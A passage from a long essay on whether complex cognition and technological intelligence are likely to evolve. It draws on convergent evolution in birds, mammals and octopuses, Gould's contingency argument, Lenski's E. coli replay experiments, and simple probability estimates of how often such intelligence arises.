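The conclusion assumes that circuits inherited from a common ancestor still develop in the same way. This is reasonable, since the same researchers had found that the cerebellum, which birds, reptiles and mammals inherited from a common ancestor, develops in the same order in all three. But development can change over evolution while the finished organ stays the same, and Rueda-Alaña and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot definitively rule out a common origin. Zaremba and colleagues also found that neurons from different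 regions of the chick pallium become similar late in development, so where a neuron starts does not always determine what it becomes.

A third study, described in Quanta Magazine, points to some common inheritance. Using deep learning, Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues found that humans, mice and chickens share stretches of DNA that influence the development of the neocortex or the DVR. Experts still disagree about whether the evidence better supports Karten's view or Puelles's.

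All of this concerns chickens, mice and geckos, which have the circuits but not the abilities of a crow or a chimpanzee. Complex cognition evolved later, in a few lineages, so it would have at least two origins even if Karten was entirely right about the circuits. If Puelles was right, crows and apes also inherited less from their common ancestor.

### One structure, enlarged several times

Mammals did start from the same structure, the cerebellum at the back of the brain. Its large side parts, or hemispheres, work closely with the neocortex. In *A cerebellar substrate for cognition evolved multiple times independently in mammals*, Smaers, Turner and colleagues (2018) compared the volume of these side parts with that of the middle of the cerebellum. In apes, toothed whales, and seals and their relatives, the side parts were 2.3 to 4.4 times as large as the team's formula predicted. In even-toed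 hoofed mammals, such as cattle, they were only 0.2 to 0.3 times as large as predicted. The family tree suggests that the three enlargements happened separately. The change was greatest in whales, because they descend from the same branch as the hoofed mammals.

Smaers and colleagues also compared primate species' results on nine kinds of test. Species with relatively larger side parts of the cerebellum did better, but the size of the whole cerebellum made no significant difference. Comparable tests don't exist for other mammals, so the researchers looked at vocal learning instead, the ability to imitate new sounds. Apart from bats, for which they had no data, the mammals known to do this have enlarged side parts, though in elephants the enlargement was not statistically significant. This is suggestive, but vocal learning is a narrow skill, and the great apes do well on other tests without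 much of it.

According to *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, primates, whales, elephants and raccoons also separately evolved von Economo neurons, large spindle-shaped cells that some researchers connect with social behaviour. Raccoons don't fit that idea well, since they are generally considered less social than apes.

### Conway Morris's case for convergence

Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist at Cambridge, thinks cases like these are typical of evolution in general. He argues in *Evolution* (Conway Morris, 2010) that convergence occurs at every level of life, from molecules to societies and minds. Viruses and some bacteria separately evolved similar protein shells, and bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms, separately evolved rotating motors for swimming. Frogs in Madagascar and in Asia evolved into similar burrowing, tree-living and torrent-living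 forms. The poisonous frogs of Madagascar have no counterpart in Asia, but they closely resemble the poison-arrow frogs of the American tropics. A summary of one of his lectures, the University of Edinburgh's *Life's Solution* (2024), adds the example of carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme that combines carbon dioxide with water and has evolved at least five times. The lecture also compares the societies of sperm whales with those of elephants.

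Conway Morris infers that only a few biological arrangements work, and that lineages repeatedly evolve them from different starting points. On this view, history affects which lineage evolves a given arrangement and when, but hardly affects whether any lineage does. Simpson's point about *Homo sapiens* would then matter little, because another species would have filled a similar role.

A critic can grant that flight evolved several times among the theropods, the group of two-legged dinosaurs that includes birds, but object that every case shared a precondition, the existence of theropods. Conway Morris replies that an older group of reptiles had already produced very similar animals. One of them, *Effigia*, had the build of an ostrich-like dinosaur, and palaeontologists had mistaken its closest known relative for one. If the preconditions are themselves convergent, one can trace them back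 step by step without ever reaching an improbable event.

This is a better argument than listing examples, but it has to hold at every step, and most of the evidence comes from recent steps. *Effigia* and the theropods were both reptiles with the same basic skeleton, and the frogs also shared a body plan. Conway Morris concedes that no definitive answer is yet possible about the origins of the major divisions of life. *On the Limits of Diversity* (Klimentidis, 2012), a review of a book by George McGhee, another palaeontologist who studies convergence, argues that convergence happens because Earth offers a limited number of ways of life and many organisms of common origin exploit each one. If common origin is part of the explanation, life that began separately on another planet might converge on other things.

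### The same workshop

Lineweaver takes this objection furthest, with eyes as the main example. Many kinds of eyes evolved in separate lineages, and convergence is the usual explanation. But their common ancestor almost certainly had simple light-sensitive organs, which Lineweaver calls proto-eyes, along with the proteins that detect light and the genes that control where such organs grow. The lineages had been apart for roughly 500 million years after sharing 3.5 billion years of history, so they were independent for only about 12 percent of their existence. They worked "in the same workshop, with the same tools", so it is hardly surprising that they evolved similar eyes.

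The same reasoning applies to brains, since the ancestor we share with dolphins already had one. Lineweaver compares the genes that adjust the brain to a limited set of switches. When thousands of species face various challenges and can respond only with the same few switches, some will end up with bigger brains. By Lineweaver's measure, octopuses have been evolving separately from us for about 15 percent of the history of life, birds for 8 percent and dolphins for 2 percent. If life in general tended to evolve heads, they should also have appeared outside the animals, but plants and fungi have none. Lineweaver allows that the first animals with heads may have kept others from evolving them.

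There is good evidence for a common toolkit, at least among mammals. Mahon's (2024) review, *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, finds that the main neurons of the cortex have remarkably consistent types, electrical properties and connections in marsupials and placentals, whose lineages separated some 150 million years ago. The inhibitory neurons common to birds and mammals are another part of the toolkit.

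But the percentages exaggerate how much of the lineages' shared history matters for cognition. For most of the 3.5 billion years, our ancestors were single cells. That period produced the cell's chemistry and genetic machinery, which bacteria and oaks also use, so it doesn't distinguish the lineages that became intelligent. Cattle and hedgehogs also share the inheritance common to dolphins and humans. If the toolkit alone led to large brains, most mammals should have them, so something in the way of life of dolphins and apes must have made the difference. In the formula for dependent trials, the toolkit is part of q, the chance that the shared precondition holds, and the separate origins are evidence about p, the chance of success when it holds.

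This limits what Lineweaver's argument can refute. It is sound against Sagan and Drake if they take intelligent dolphins as evidence that life anywhere tends towards intelligence, but it does little against the claim that a planet with animals like ours would probably produce complex cognition. The argument also weakens Mayr's comparison between intelligence and eyes. The 40 or more origins of eyes that he counts relied on a common toolkit too, so they are not independent trials.

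### Birds and mammals as competitors

Lineages can also influence each other after they separate. *Was the K-T event a Great Filter?*, an essay on the extinction of the dinosaurs, points out that species evolve in response to an environment made up largely of other species. Predators that learn quickly put pressure on their prey to learn quickly too, and rivals for the same food may do the same to each other. Birds and mammals have lived together on land for more than 150 million years. If each helped to make the other clever, they are a single case, or at least less than two independent trials.

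Clever lineages would then tend to appear together or not at all, as they do when they depend on a shared precondition. But the effect may be small. Living alongside mammals is not enough to produce a crow's abilities, since lizards, frogs and snakes have also done so and show nothing like them. Crows probably compete more with other crows than with any mammal, and the social skills of apes and elephants are mainly useful within their own species. Octopuses are a clearer case of independence because they live in the sea, though seals and toothed whales hunt them there. Evidence that relative brain size rose in step in birds and mammals might support the idea, but both groups were also responding to the same changes in climate and vegetation.

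### Whether it is one kind of intelligence

Many comparative psychologists think of intelligence as a general ability to reason, plan and control impulses, which species have in different amounts and which quite different brains can support. Barton and Barrett deny that any such ability exists, and they object to treating brain size as a measure of a single ability. Robert Barton does not object to measuring brains, and he took part in the large studies of mammal and vertebrate brain size.

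They argue that cognition is inseparable from sensing and moving. In primates, visual signals spread far beyond the areas of the cortex that first receive them, and some of the areas that handle vision also contribute to attention, working memory and number, so it is unclear where seeing stops and thinking starts. The body also affects cognition. When researchers performed sleight-of-hand tricks for three species of monkey, the monkeys' expectations depended on how far their own thumbs could oppose their fingers. Babies who fail a standard test of whether they remember where an object is hidden can pass it if an experimenter puts weights on their arms.

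Barton and Barrett think that researchers have unknowingly taken human abilities as the standard. A well-known paper asked whether crows are "feathered apes", but nobody judges apes by how much they resemble crows. Octopuses fit the human pattern worst. Most of their neurons are in their arms, and a severed arm keeps exploring in complex ways. Many biologists think that larger brains go with a more social life in mammals, but they don't among octopuses and their relatives.

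If this is right, the animals in the table did not all evolve the same kind of intelligence. The tree-of-life argument can accept this, because at this stage it requires only that separate lineages came to solve new problems flexibly. They could do so through different mental processes, just as birds and bats fly with quite different wings. The difference would undermine an argument that needed the animals to be at different points in a single progression ending with humans. Barton and Barrett accept that distantly related animals show intelligent behaviour, but object to assuming that similar mental processes lie behind it.

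Barton and Barrett object to the comparison with flight because speed and acceleration can be measured directly and intelligence cannot. That makes it hard to say how much cognition an animal has, but we can still say whether it solved a particular problem. There is also some evidence that species good at one skill tend to be good at others. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* describes similar trends in innovation, tool use and brain size among birds and among non-human primates, and the primates' results on nine kinds of test are hard to explain if each skill evolved separately. But primates have similar hands and eyes, which could explain some of the pattern.

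Biologists therefore have to count abilities rather than measure degrees of intelligence. Apes, elephants, dolphins, and many crows and parrots combine flexible problem solving with elaborate social lives. Octopuses, which evolved most independently of the others, solve problems well but have little social life, so they meet only part of the definition of complex cognition.

### How many origins

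Apes, including us, count as one origin of complex cognition, and toothed whales and elephants as one each. Crows and parrots probably reached it separately. Their last common ancestor lived more than 50 million years ago, and most of its other descendants are ordinary small birds. Octopuses bring the total to six, or five if crows and parrots share an origin. Capuchin monkeys, which also use tools, might add another.

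But these origins did not all start from the same place, and a count is only meaningful together with its starting point.

| Starting point | Groups that reached complex cognition separately | What evolved separately |
|---|---|---|
| A small mammal, about 100 million years ago | Apes, toothed whales, elephants | Much larger brains and the abilities that go with them, on a common mammalian plan |
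| A lizard-like animal, about 320 million years ago | Mammals, birds | The same, and probably most of the sensory circuits |
| A small sea animal, about 600 million years ago | Vertebrates, octopuses | The complex brain itself |

Barton and Barrett list arthropods, such as insects and crabs, as a third group that independently evolved a complex centralised brain. All three groups move in complicated ways, and the brain may have evolved to control movement before any lineage used it for much else. Whether the cleverest arthropods, such as bees, have complex cognition depends on the definition, and leaving them out keeps the count of separate lineages low.

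We can use the count to estimate roughly how common complex cognition should be on planets that already have animals like the small sea creature in the last row. Let m be the average number of origins on such a planet, not counting the one that produced its observers. If octopuses are the only other independent case on Earth, m is probably at least 0.05, since a lower value would give less than a 5 percent chance of even one such case. By the same reasoning, the minimum rises to 0.36 if birds also count as a full case, and to about 1.4 if toothed whales and elephants do too. The last figure is too high, because whales and elephants began with a mammal's brain.

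Octopuses are less biased evidence than our own lineage because we could have been here to count cases of complex cognition even if no octopus had ever learned anything. The lowest figure still depends on accepting the octopus, a mostly solitary problem solver, as one of those cases. If complex cognition must include social skill, we have to turn to birds, whose ancestors already had a vertebrate brain when they split from ours.

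## Events that happened once and experiments that replay evolution

The estimates of how common complex cognition should be took for granted a planet that already had something like the small sea animal from which octopuses and vertebrates descend. Life on Earth took about three billion years to produce that animal, and several steps along the way seem to have happened only once. This leads to the contingency objection to the tree-of-life argument. All the clever lineages descend from one ancestor, and if that ancestor evolved by luck, we learn nothing about other planets by counting those lineages.

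### Gould's tape

Gould gave the objection its best-known form in *Wonderful Life* (1989), a book about the Burgess Shale, a bed of rock in the Canadian Rockies that preserves soft-bodied animals about 505 million years old. He thought these animals had a wider range of basic designs than animals have today, and that luck mostly decided which designs survived. If ten designs out of a hundred survive at random, there are more than 17 trillion possible sets of survivors. Gould argued that if *Pikaia*, a Burgess animal that was an early relative of the vertebrates, had died out, there would have been no vertebrates, including people. Palaeontologists have since placed some of the strangest fossils in known groups, so the range of designs was probably narrower than he believed. Luck could still have decided which of them survived.

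Gould asked readers to imagine rewinding the tape of life to some time in the past and replaying it. He doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve again, even in a million replays. The philosopher John Beatty pointed out in *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006) that Gould had described two different experiments.

A replay of evolution can start from exactly the same conditions, so that only chance along the way can change the outcome. Mutations occur at random, and even a useful one can vanish if its few carriers happen to die. A replay can also start with some small detail changed, to see whether the difference grows or fades. The difference can fade in the way that a marble ends up at the bottom of a bowl whichever side it rolls down. Conway Morris thinks evolution is like the bowl. Gould thought that even a slight change to an early event would send evolution into "a radically different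 channel".

Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, treat both kinds of sensitivity as features of any process that has several possible paths and in which earlier events change the odds of later ones. For the tree-of-life argument, the timing of a chance event matters more. The argument needs lineages that differ from one another, and chance events can make them differ only after they separate, because earlier events affect all of them alike.

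### Luck before the branches separate

When many lineages depend on the same earlier event, the chance that any of them evolves high intelligence can't exceed the chance of that event. But the event may itself have had many chances to happen. Microbes lived in enormous numbers for well over a billion years before the complex cell evolved, and any of their lineages might have produced it. The tree-of-life argument therefore applies to the complex cell too, since only one microbial lineage had to succeed. A shared precondition is a severe bottleneck only if it was improbable across the whole earlier tree. This reasoning doesn't extend to the origin of life, because there were no earlier lineages in which it could have happened.

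Chance events from outside, such as the asteroid that hit Earth 66 million years ago, can also shape evolution. The main groups of animals had separated long before the impact, yet it affected all of them at once. Gould argued that species survive such a disaster through traits that evolved for other reasons and happen to help. Without the impact, mammals might have stayed small, and there might be no apes, elephants or whales. But crows and parrots are descended from dinosaurs, and octopuses belong to a lineage that was already distinct when the asteroid hit. The impact probably had a large effect on which animals became clever, but it is much less clear that it affected whether any did.

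### What every clever animal inherited

Biologists and astronomers have proposed several events as shared preconditions of animal cognition.

| Precondition | Known origins | What complicates the count |
|---|---|---|
| The complex cell | One | Other attempts may have died out |
| Animals | One | Many-celled bodies evolved many times |
| Nervous systems | One, or possibly two | Comb jellies may have evolved theirs separately |
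| Heads | One, by Lineweaver's account | Only animals that move about have much use for one |

Complex cells have a nucleus and, in nearly all cases, mitochondria, which release energy from food. They make up all animals, plants and fungi, and all descend from a single ancestor. *Uniting sex and eukaryote origins in an emerging oxygenic world* notes that this could be because only one group of microbes ever began to evolve into complex cells, or because several did and all but one died out.

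Animals also have a single ancestor, but plants, fungi and several kinds of seaweed evolved many-celled bodies separately. *The Cosmic Zoo* argues that such bodies evolve fairly quickly when conditions are right. So if there was a rare event, it was the evolution of a body that eats other organisms and moves with muscles.

Biologists disagree about whether nerve cells evolved once or twice. Leonid Moroz and colleagues reported in 2014 that comb jellies, which look like jellyfish but are only distantly related to them, lack many of the genes and signalling chemicals that nerve cells use in other animals, and proposed that nerve cells evolved twice. Other biologists think that nerve cells evolved once and that sponges, which have none, lost them. A second origin would suggest that nerve cells are not very hard to evolve once there are animals. But the nerve cells of octopuses and apes have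 the same origin on either view, so a second origin would not make the two lineages more independent of each other.

Lineweaver's evidence about heads comes from a family tree of all life with about 60 main branches. Heads occur on only one of them, and he traces them to a single species that lived 600 or 700 million years ago. However, a head is useful to an animal that moves forwards and meets food and danger at the front. Bacteria, oaks and mushrooms don't live like that, so they may lack heads only because they aren't animals. Treating heads as a further improbable step, after the origin of animals, would then be double counting.

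An essay in The Conversation calculates the odds of a similar chain of steps. It notes that examples of repeated evolution, such as wolves and marsupial wolves or the separate origins of eyes, jaws and legs, all lie within one group, complex animals. It then lists seven steps to human intelligence: life, photosynthesis, the complex cell, sex, complex animals, skeletons and intelligence. If each step has a 10 percent chance, all seven happen on one habitable planet in 10 million, and if each has a 1 percent chance, on one in 100 trillion.

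The percentages are illustrative, and the list has more steps than are needed to estimate how often complex cognition evolves where there is life. The origin of life drops out because f_i concerns planets that already have it. Sex and the complex cell may be one event, since the last common ancestor of all complex cells already reproduced sexually. Skeletons drop out because octopuses have complex cognition without them. That leaves photosynthesis, the complex cell, complex animals and cognition, which at 10 percent each gives one in 10,000 planets with life. This is still small, though a thousand times larger than one in 10 million, and it depends entirely on the assumed 10 percent.

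### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Gould thought nobody could perform his experiment of replaying evolution, but microbiologists have since done it on a small scale. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor. Each day his laboratory moves one percent of each population into fresh liquid, and every 500 generations it freezes a sample. The bacteria revive when thawed, so the researchers can rerun evolution from any of these samples.

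The liquid contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and also citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. A population that could use the citrate would have far more food. None of the 12 populations evolved this ability for about 31,000 generations, or 15 years. Then one did, and its numbers rose several-fold. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reported that after 30 years no other population had evolved it.

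There were two likely explanations. Citrate use might require one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might require an earlier mutation that did not itself allow citrate use but made the later change possible. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations in 2008 by restarting the successful population from samples taken at 16 points in its history. If a single rare mutation was responsible, early and late samples should have evolved citrate use equally often. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* describes three sets of replays, with about 3,200 populations in all. Citrate use evolved again in 17 of them, all restarted from generation 20,000 or later, so some mutation had evidently made it more likely by then.

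Later work by Blount and colleagues suggested that the ability to use citrate would have been slightly beneficial in the original ancestor, but that early mutations improving growth on glucose then made it harmful. Further mutations, some of them apparently adaptations to a waste product called acetate, made it slightly beneficial again. By then, competition for glucose had become less fierce, so weak citrate users could last long enough to improve.

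Scott Minnich and Carolyn Hovde deny that any of this demonstrates contingency. In a letter, *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025), they report that when they grew another strain of *E. coli* with citrate as its only source of carbon, bacteria that could use citrate appeared within 12 to 100 generations. Such bacteria also appeared after a week or two in Lenski's growth medium when the researchers transferred them to fresh medium weekly instead of daily. Lenski's strain has a defect in a gene needed to recover a by-product of citrate use, and Minnich and Hovde think that with an intact strain all 12 flasks would soon have evolved the ability to use citrate.

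This is good evidence that citrate use is not intrinsically hard for *E. coli*. But it doesn't explain why only the later samples succeeded in the replays, unless they already carried an enabling mutation that supplied part of what was needed. If one broken gene and a daily timetable can delay an innovation by 15 years, small differences at the start have mattered a great deal.

The long-term E. coli experiment somewhat supports the tree-of-life argument, although it is often cited against the idea that evolution is predictable. One of the 12 populations evolved to use citrate, and an experiment with only one population would probably not have produced this result. The enabling mutation arose after the populations had separated, so each had its own chance of it. Dependence on a particular history makes each branch less likely to succeed, but more branches can make up for that. They could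 not have done so if citrate use had required a mutation inherited from the common ancestor and the ancestor had lacked it.

### When outcomes repeat

Citrate use is an exception even within Lenski's experiment, where all 12 populations evolved faster growth and larger cells. Many of the same genes mutated in several populations, though seldom at the same position. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies and often found the same pattern. Fitness (success in surviving and reproducing) is the most repeatable outcome, followed by particular traits and then the underlying mutations.

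The effects of different histories can also fade. Michael Travisano and colleagues took bacteria from each of the 12 populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and moved them to another sugar, maltose. At first the populations differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose, but after 1,000 generations most of the difference had gone. Other experiments found lasting differences, especially between populations that had spent longer apart or had lived in less similar conditions.

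Groups of islands are the closest thing in nature to a set of replays. WashU's *Replaying the tape of life* gives the Caribbean lizards called anoles as an example of lineages evolving under similar conditions. The biologist Jonathan Losos, one of Blount's co-authors, has studied them for decades. On Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico, anoles that run on broad trunks near the ground have long legs, and those that creep along twigs have short ones. DNA shows that the similar lizards on different islands are mostly not each other's closest relatives, so the same specialists evolved several times. However, they all started as anoles, with the same body and much the same genes.

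Chitons, a group of armoured molluscs, show how a lineage's history can limit its later evolution without fixing the result. They evolved two kinds of visual system, each twice. Lineages with more openings for nerves in their shell plates evolved thousands of simple eyespots, while those with fewer evolved hundreds of more elaborate eyes. Quanta Magazine's *Mollusk Eyes Reveal How Future Evolution Depends on the Past* (2024) describes this as a rare natural case of an early fork determining what came later, although all four lineages evolved the ability to see.

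More distant relatives often solve the same problem in different ways. A woodpecker drills for grubs with its beak and extracts them with its tongue, while the aye-aye, a lemur, gnaws into the wood with its teeth and pulls them out with a long thin finger. Blount and colleagues conclude that evolution is surprisingly repeatable among close relatives, and that different outcomes become more likely as lineages' histories diverge. They cannot quantify this repeatability, because biologists have lists of the lineages that converged but seldom know how many others faced the same conditions without converging. Sabre teeth, for example, evolved at least five times among mammals, but nobody knows how many predators could have evolved them but didn't.

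Life on another planet would share no history with ours, so from this finding we should expect its animals to look very different. Flexible problem solving might still evolve there, since functions tend to recur more reliably than specific anatomy, though citrate use shows that even a useful function may not recur.

### Unlikely, or likely but exclusive

The fact that an event happened only once is weaker evidence that it was improbable than people often assume. The event must have happened at least once on any planet where its descendants are around to ask about it. If we assume for the moment that separate origins don't affect one another, the evidence that the event is improbable is that it didn't happen again.

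| Average number of origins per planet | Planets with at least one | Of those, planets with exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 63% | 58% |
| 3 | 95% | 16% |
| 4.5 | 99% | 5% |

A single origin is therefore less than twice as likely for an extremely rare event as for one that happens once per planet on average. It is strong evidence only against averages of about three or more. Several one-time events together are stronger evidence. If four events each happened once per planet on average, all four would be unique on only 11 percent of the planets that had them all. But people who list improbable steps pick the unique ones and leave out requirements that evolved repeatedly, such as eyes and many-celled bodies.

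Some events may also look unique because we have lost the evidence of similar ones. In 2006 the palaeobiologist Geerat Vermeij compared 23 innovations that biologists had considered unique, including the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language, with 55 that had evolved more than once. The unique ones were much older on average. Vermeij thought the poor record of early life explained this better than early evolution being less repeatable. He checked three innovations that had each evolved many times in molluscs. Between 28 and 71 percent of the groups with them contained five species or fewer, and nobody would detect groups that small from the early history of life. He also argued that some unique innovations have close equivalents. UC Davis reports his example of barnacles, which are crustaceans but live much as clams do when adult.

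*Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* contrasts Vermeij's conclusion with that of Conte and colleagues, who found that lineages use the same genes for the same adaptation less often the longer they have been apart. Both may be right, since Vermeij's conclusion is about functions and theirs is about genes. Vermeij's later research with Tracy Thomson complicates his case more. According to UC Davis' *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks has Declined*, they counted 96 unique traits in molluscs. Of these, 46 appeared in the group's first 96 million years, about one every 2 million years, and 50 appeared in the next 444 million, about one every 9 million. Molluscs leave plenty of shells, so lost records are a less convincing explanation for this early concentration, and Vermeij now says that unique events happen in the earliest stages of a history.

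Incumbency could also explain why something evolved only once, even if no records were lost. The first lineage to evolve it may leave no opportunity for others, which *The Cosmic Zoo* calls "pulling up the ladder". Darwin suggested in a letter that new life doesn't keep arising because existing life would eat it.

Capturing energy from light evolved twice, and Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026), in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, worked out how the two existing systems could keep others from evolving. One uses retinal, a pigment related to vitamin A, in a single small protein that pumps one proton across a membrane for each particle of light absorbed. The other uses chlorophyll in machinery at least five times as heavy, which typically pumps two to four. In the paper's model, the chlorophyll system does better in dim light and the retinal system in bright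 light, and the advantage switches at less than a tenth of full sunlight. The two systems together cover every level of brightness, so a new one, crude at first, would face a better competitor wherever it appeared.

Burnetti and colleagues also explain why the first light-capturing system didn't exclude the second. Chlorophyll systems can help build sugars from carbon dioxide and retinal systems can't, so an early chlorophyll user had something to gain even where retinal was established. This suggests that retinal came first. Burnetti and colleagues think the complex cell and life itself may likewise have been easy to evolve the first time and hard to evolve again. For light capture, they have two origins and a detailed account of the competition, but they have neither for the complex cell. They say it is unclear whether that step was improbable or the first complex cells shut out any others.

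It matters a lot for the tree-of-life argument whether complex cells arose only once because they were improbable or because the first ones prevented others from arising. If they were improbable, few planets would get past this step. If they were likely but the first ones shut out the rest, most planets with microbes would eventually have complex cells, and their single origin would be no obstacle to later evolution.

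Several kinds of evidence could help to decide:

- **Isolated places.** If early arrivals shut out later ones, the innovation should evolve again where they are absent. Lenski's flasks are sealed off from one another, so no citrate user in one flask could have held back the other 11. Hot springs above about 60°C contain microbes but no complex cells, and no second kind has evolved there, although the heat itself may be the reason.
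- **Mass extinctions.** Removing the incumbents should give others a chance. Vermeij and Thomson found smaller bursts of new mollusc traits after mass extinctions, but these were new traits and not repeats of old ones.
- **Extinct rivals.** Fossils of complex cells from outside the known family would show that the step happened more than once. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler argued that a trait built from many genes should leave traces even in lineages that lost it, as Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) recount in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, but a lineage that died out completely leaves no descendants to examine.
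- **Mechanisms.** Enrique Muro and colleagues argued in 2025 that the complex cell was a likely outcome, because simpler cells were reaching the limit of their ability to find new proteins. If biologists could reconstruct the steps and estimate how hard each was, they wouldn't have to rely on counting origins.

New Zealand is a partial test of what happens without incumbents. It had no native land mammals except bats, and birds and giant insects took over many of the roles that mammals fill elsewhere. Blount and colleagues cite it as evidence for contingency because its animals are so unlike those of other countries. It is also evidence that roles seldom stay empty, since the animals have familiar ways of life despite their different body plans.

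### Powell's middle position

The philosopher Russell Powell builds on this distinction in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020). He agrees with Gould that much of the evidence for convergence is weaker than it appears, because the lineages inherited the same developmental machinery, as Lineweaver also argues. So he allows that the basic body plans of animals may be accidents of Earth's history that would not recur.

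Powell thinks some kind of mind is a repeatable outcome of evolution, even if the bodies it occurs in are not. His evidence is that vertebrates, arthropods and the group that includes octopuses have very different bodies, yet separately evolved eyes that form images and brains that combine information from the senses to guide action.

Powell's argument is more persuasive than a list of convergences because it discounts shared inheritance before counting cases. But all three cases arose among animals, whose common ancestor already had nerve cells and probably some simple way of sensing light. The evidence therefore bears on what active animals tend to evolve, but it leaves open how many planets with life have animals.

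## From complex cognition to technological intelligence

Even on a planet with animals, several lineages may become clever without any of them building a radio telescope. Complex cognition has evolved separately five or six times on Earth, and only one of those origins led to a technology that keeps improving. Lineweaver sees this as a reason to doubt that the evolution of clever animals makes technological ones likely.

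### Twenty million years without a telescope

Dolphins and their relatives had large brains by about 20 million years ago, but Lineweaver points out that they have not built a radio telescope in the time since. Octopuses have evolved separately from us for about 600 million years and have not built one either. So a high EQ may be necessary for technology, but it is not sufficient. Lineweaver adds that an animal with no hands that lives under water may be unable to build a telescope, or have no interest in one. It also could not smelt metal over a fire.

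The figure for octopuses is misleading because, as Mussini argues, their intelligence is fairly recent. The nautilus, a shelled relative that probably resembles their early ancestors, has a simple brain that forms a ring around its gullet. The ancestors of octopuses lost their shells, perhaps because agile animals without shells did better in complicated habitats full of predatory fish. The folded brains of some coastal octopuses probably evolved later still, since the vampire squid, an early offshoot of the octopus branch, has a smooth brain.

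The dolphins' 20 million years without technology are a more serious objection, but that is a short time for a rare event. If a clever lineage took 100 million years on average to develop technology, with the same chance in every million years, it would have an 82 percent chance of going 20 million years without doing so. By Mussini's dates, toothed whales, elephants, crows, parrots, the cleverest Old World monkeys and the cleverest New World monkeys have been clever for a combined total of a little over 100 million years. With the same average wait, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of the six groups had developed technology. The lack of technology in these groups is therefore good evidence only against average waits shorter than about 40 million years.

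Mussini expects complex life on Earth to last at least another 800 million years. If eight clever lineages survived that long and each took a billion years on average to develop technology, the chance that at least one would do so would be over 99 percent. If the average were 100 billion years, the chance would be about 6 percent. Dolphins' lack of technology so far is consistent with either average.

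This calculation gives every lineage the same chance, but Lineweaver's remark about hands suggests that their chances differ. If dolphins can't develop technology however intelligent they become, their 20 million years don't count as a trial, so they are evidence neither for nor against the tree-of-life argument. Excluding dolphins does leave the argument with fewer lineages to rely on.

Lineweaver also objects to Sagan's category of the "functional equivalent of humans". Sagan defined the category so narrowly that only one species on Earth belongs to it, then assumed it was broad enough to include many aliens. Lineweaver thinks a general group with one known member is a contradiction. Our closest relatives all live on Earth, so if none of them belongs to the group, he sees no reason to expect members among creatures unrelated to us.

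But abilities don't always follow ancestry. Insects were the only flying animals for roughly 100 million years, until pterosaurs, and later birds and bats, evolved flight too. All three are more closely related to fish than to insects, so a category with one member can later gain others that are only distantly related to the first. Lineweaver is right, though, that one case can't show how broad a category is. We know that flight doesn't require feathers because bats fly without them. We know of no second technological species that could show which human traits technology requires, so we cannot tell how many pathways Sagan should have added up.

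### Cumulative culture

Many animals have culture in the sense that members of a group learn habits from one another. Humans also have cumulative culture, in which people keep improvements and build on them. Researchers compare this to a ratchet, which turns only one way. Nobody could invent a radio telescope from scratch; its builders relied on centuries of earlier work on metals, electricity and mathematics.

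A simple model shows how much this depends on accurate copying. Suppose each generation learns a fraction f of the techniques that the previous one knew, and adds a new techniques of its own. The number of techniques stops growing when losses equal gains, which happens at:

number of techniques = a / (1 − f)

If each generation invents one new technique, a group that copies half of what its elders know ends up with two techniques. A group that copies 90 percent ends up with ten, and one that copies 99 percent ends up with 100, though its inventors are no cleverer. A modest improvement in learning can therefore produce a large difference in technology, and a species could appear to make a sudden leap even though its abilities had changed only gradually.

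Mussini says cumulative culture requires at least a general ability to learn and solve problems, social life, tool use, and ordinary culture. A species also needs hands or a substitute for them, and teaching or language would greatly improve copying. Dornhaus emphasizes cooperation between unrelated individuals and true imitation, which means understanding how another individual solved a problem and learning from it. Both seem especially, and perhaps uniquely, human.

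Most of Mussini's requirements have evolved several times, and often together.

| Group | Tools | Learned traditions | When these abilities probably arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World monkeys and apes | Stones and sticks, in several species | Yes | Within the last 18 million years |
| New World monkeys | Stones, in capuchins | Yes | Within the last 27 million years |
| Toothed whales | A few, in some dolphins | Yes | Mostly within the last 20 million years |
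| Elephants | Branches as fly swats, and more in captivity | Social learning | Between 30 and 8 million years ago |
| Crows | Hooked probes, in New Caledonian crows | Yes | Within the last 15 million years |
| Parrots | Sets of tools, in Goffin's cockatoos | Possibly | 30 to 40 million years ago |
| Octopuses | Shelters that they carry with them | Little evidence | Uncertain, probably within the last 100 million years |

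New Caledonian crows may come closest to cumulative culture. They cut probes from twigs and leaves to extract food, and pass the technique on. The designs differ from place to place in ways the local environment doesn't explain, as if birds had modified an older design step by step. But unlike in humans, the process doesn't seem to be open-ended. Goffin's cockatoos make one tool for wedging, one for piercing and one for extracting, and use them in sequence. Both birds make tools with their beaks, so toolmaking doesn't require hands. Octopuses have eight dexterous arms but live mostly alone. Whales have elaborate traditions but little to make tools with.

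### Why the combination is recent

Lineweaver asks what filled the niche for intelligence a billion years ago, if there is such a niche. Mussini's evidence suggests that no lineage was able to fill it yet. Animals existed for more than 400 million years before any known lineage combined social life, tool use and high intelligence, and at least eight have done so in the last 100 million. Mussini gets eight by counting two groups of monkeys separately from the apes. The troodontids, the dinosaurs with the largest brains for their size, had EQs similar to those of ostriches and chickens.

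Some scientists have wondered whether an earlier species on Earth could have built a civilisation and left no trace. Mills and colleagues note that its remains would be hard to recognise after so long. Mussini replies that a technological species should have had relatives and ancestors with some of the necessary traits, and the fossil record has no convincing candidates outside the groups that are clever today.

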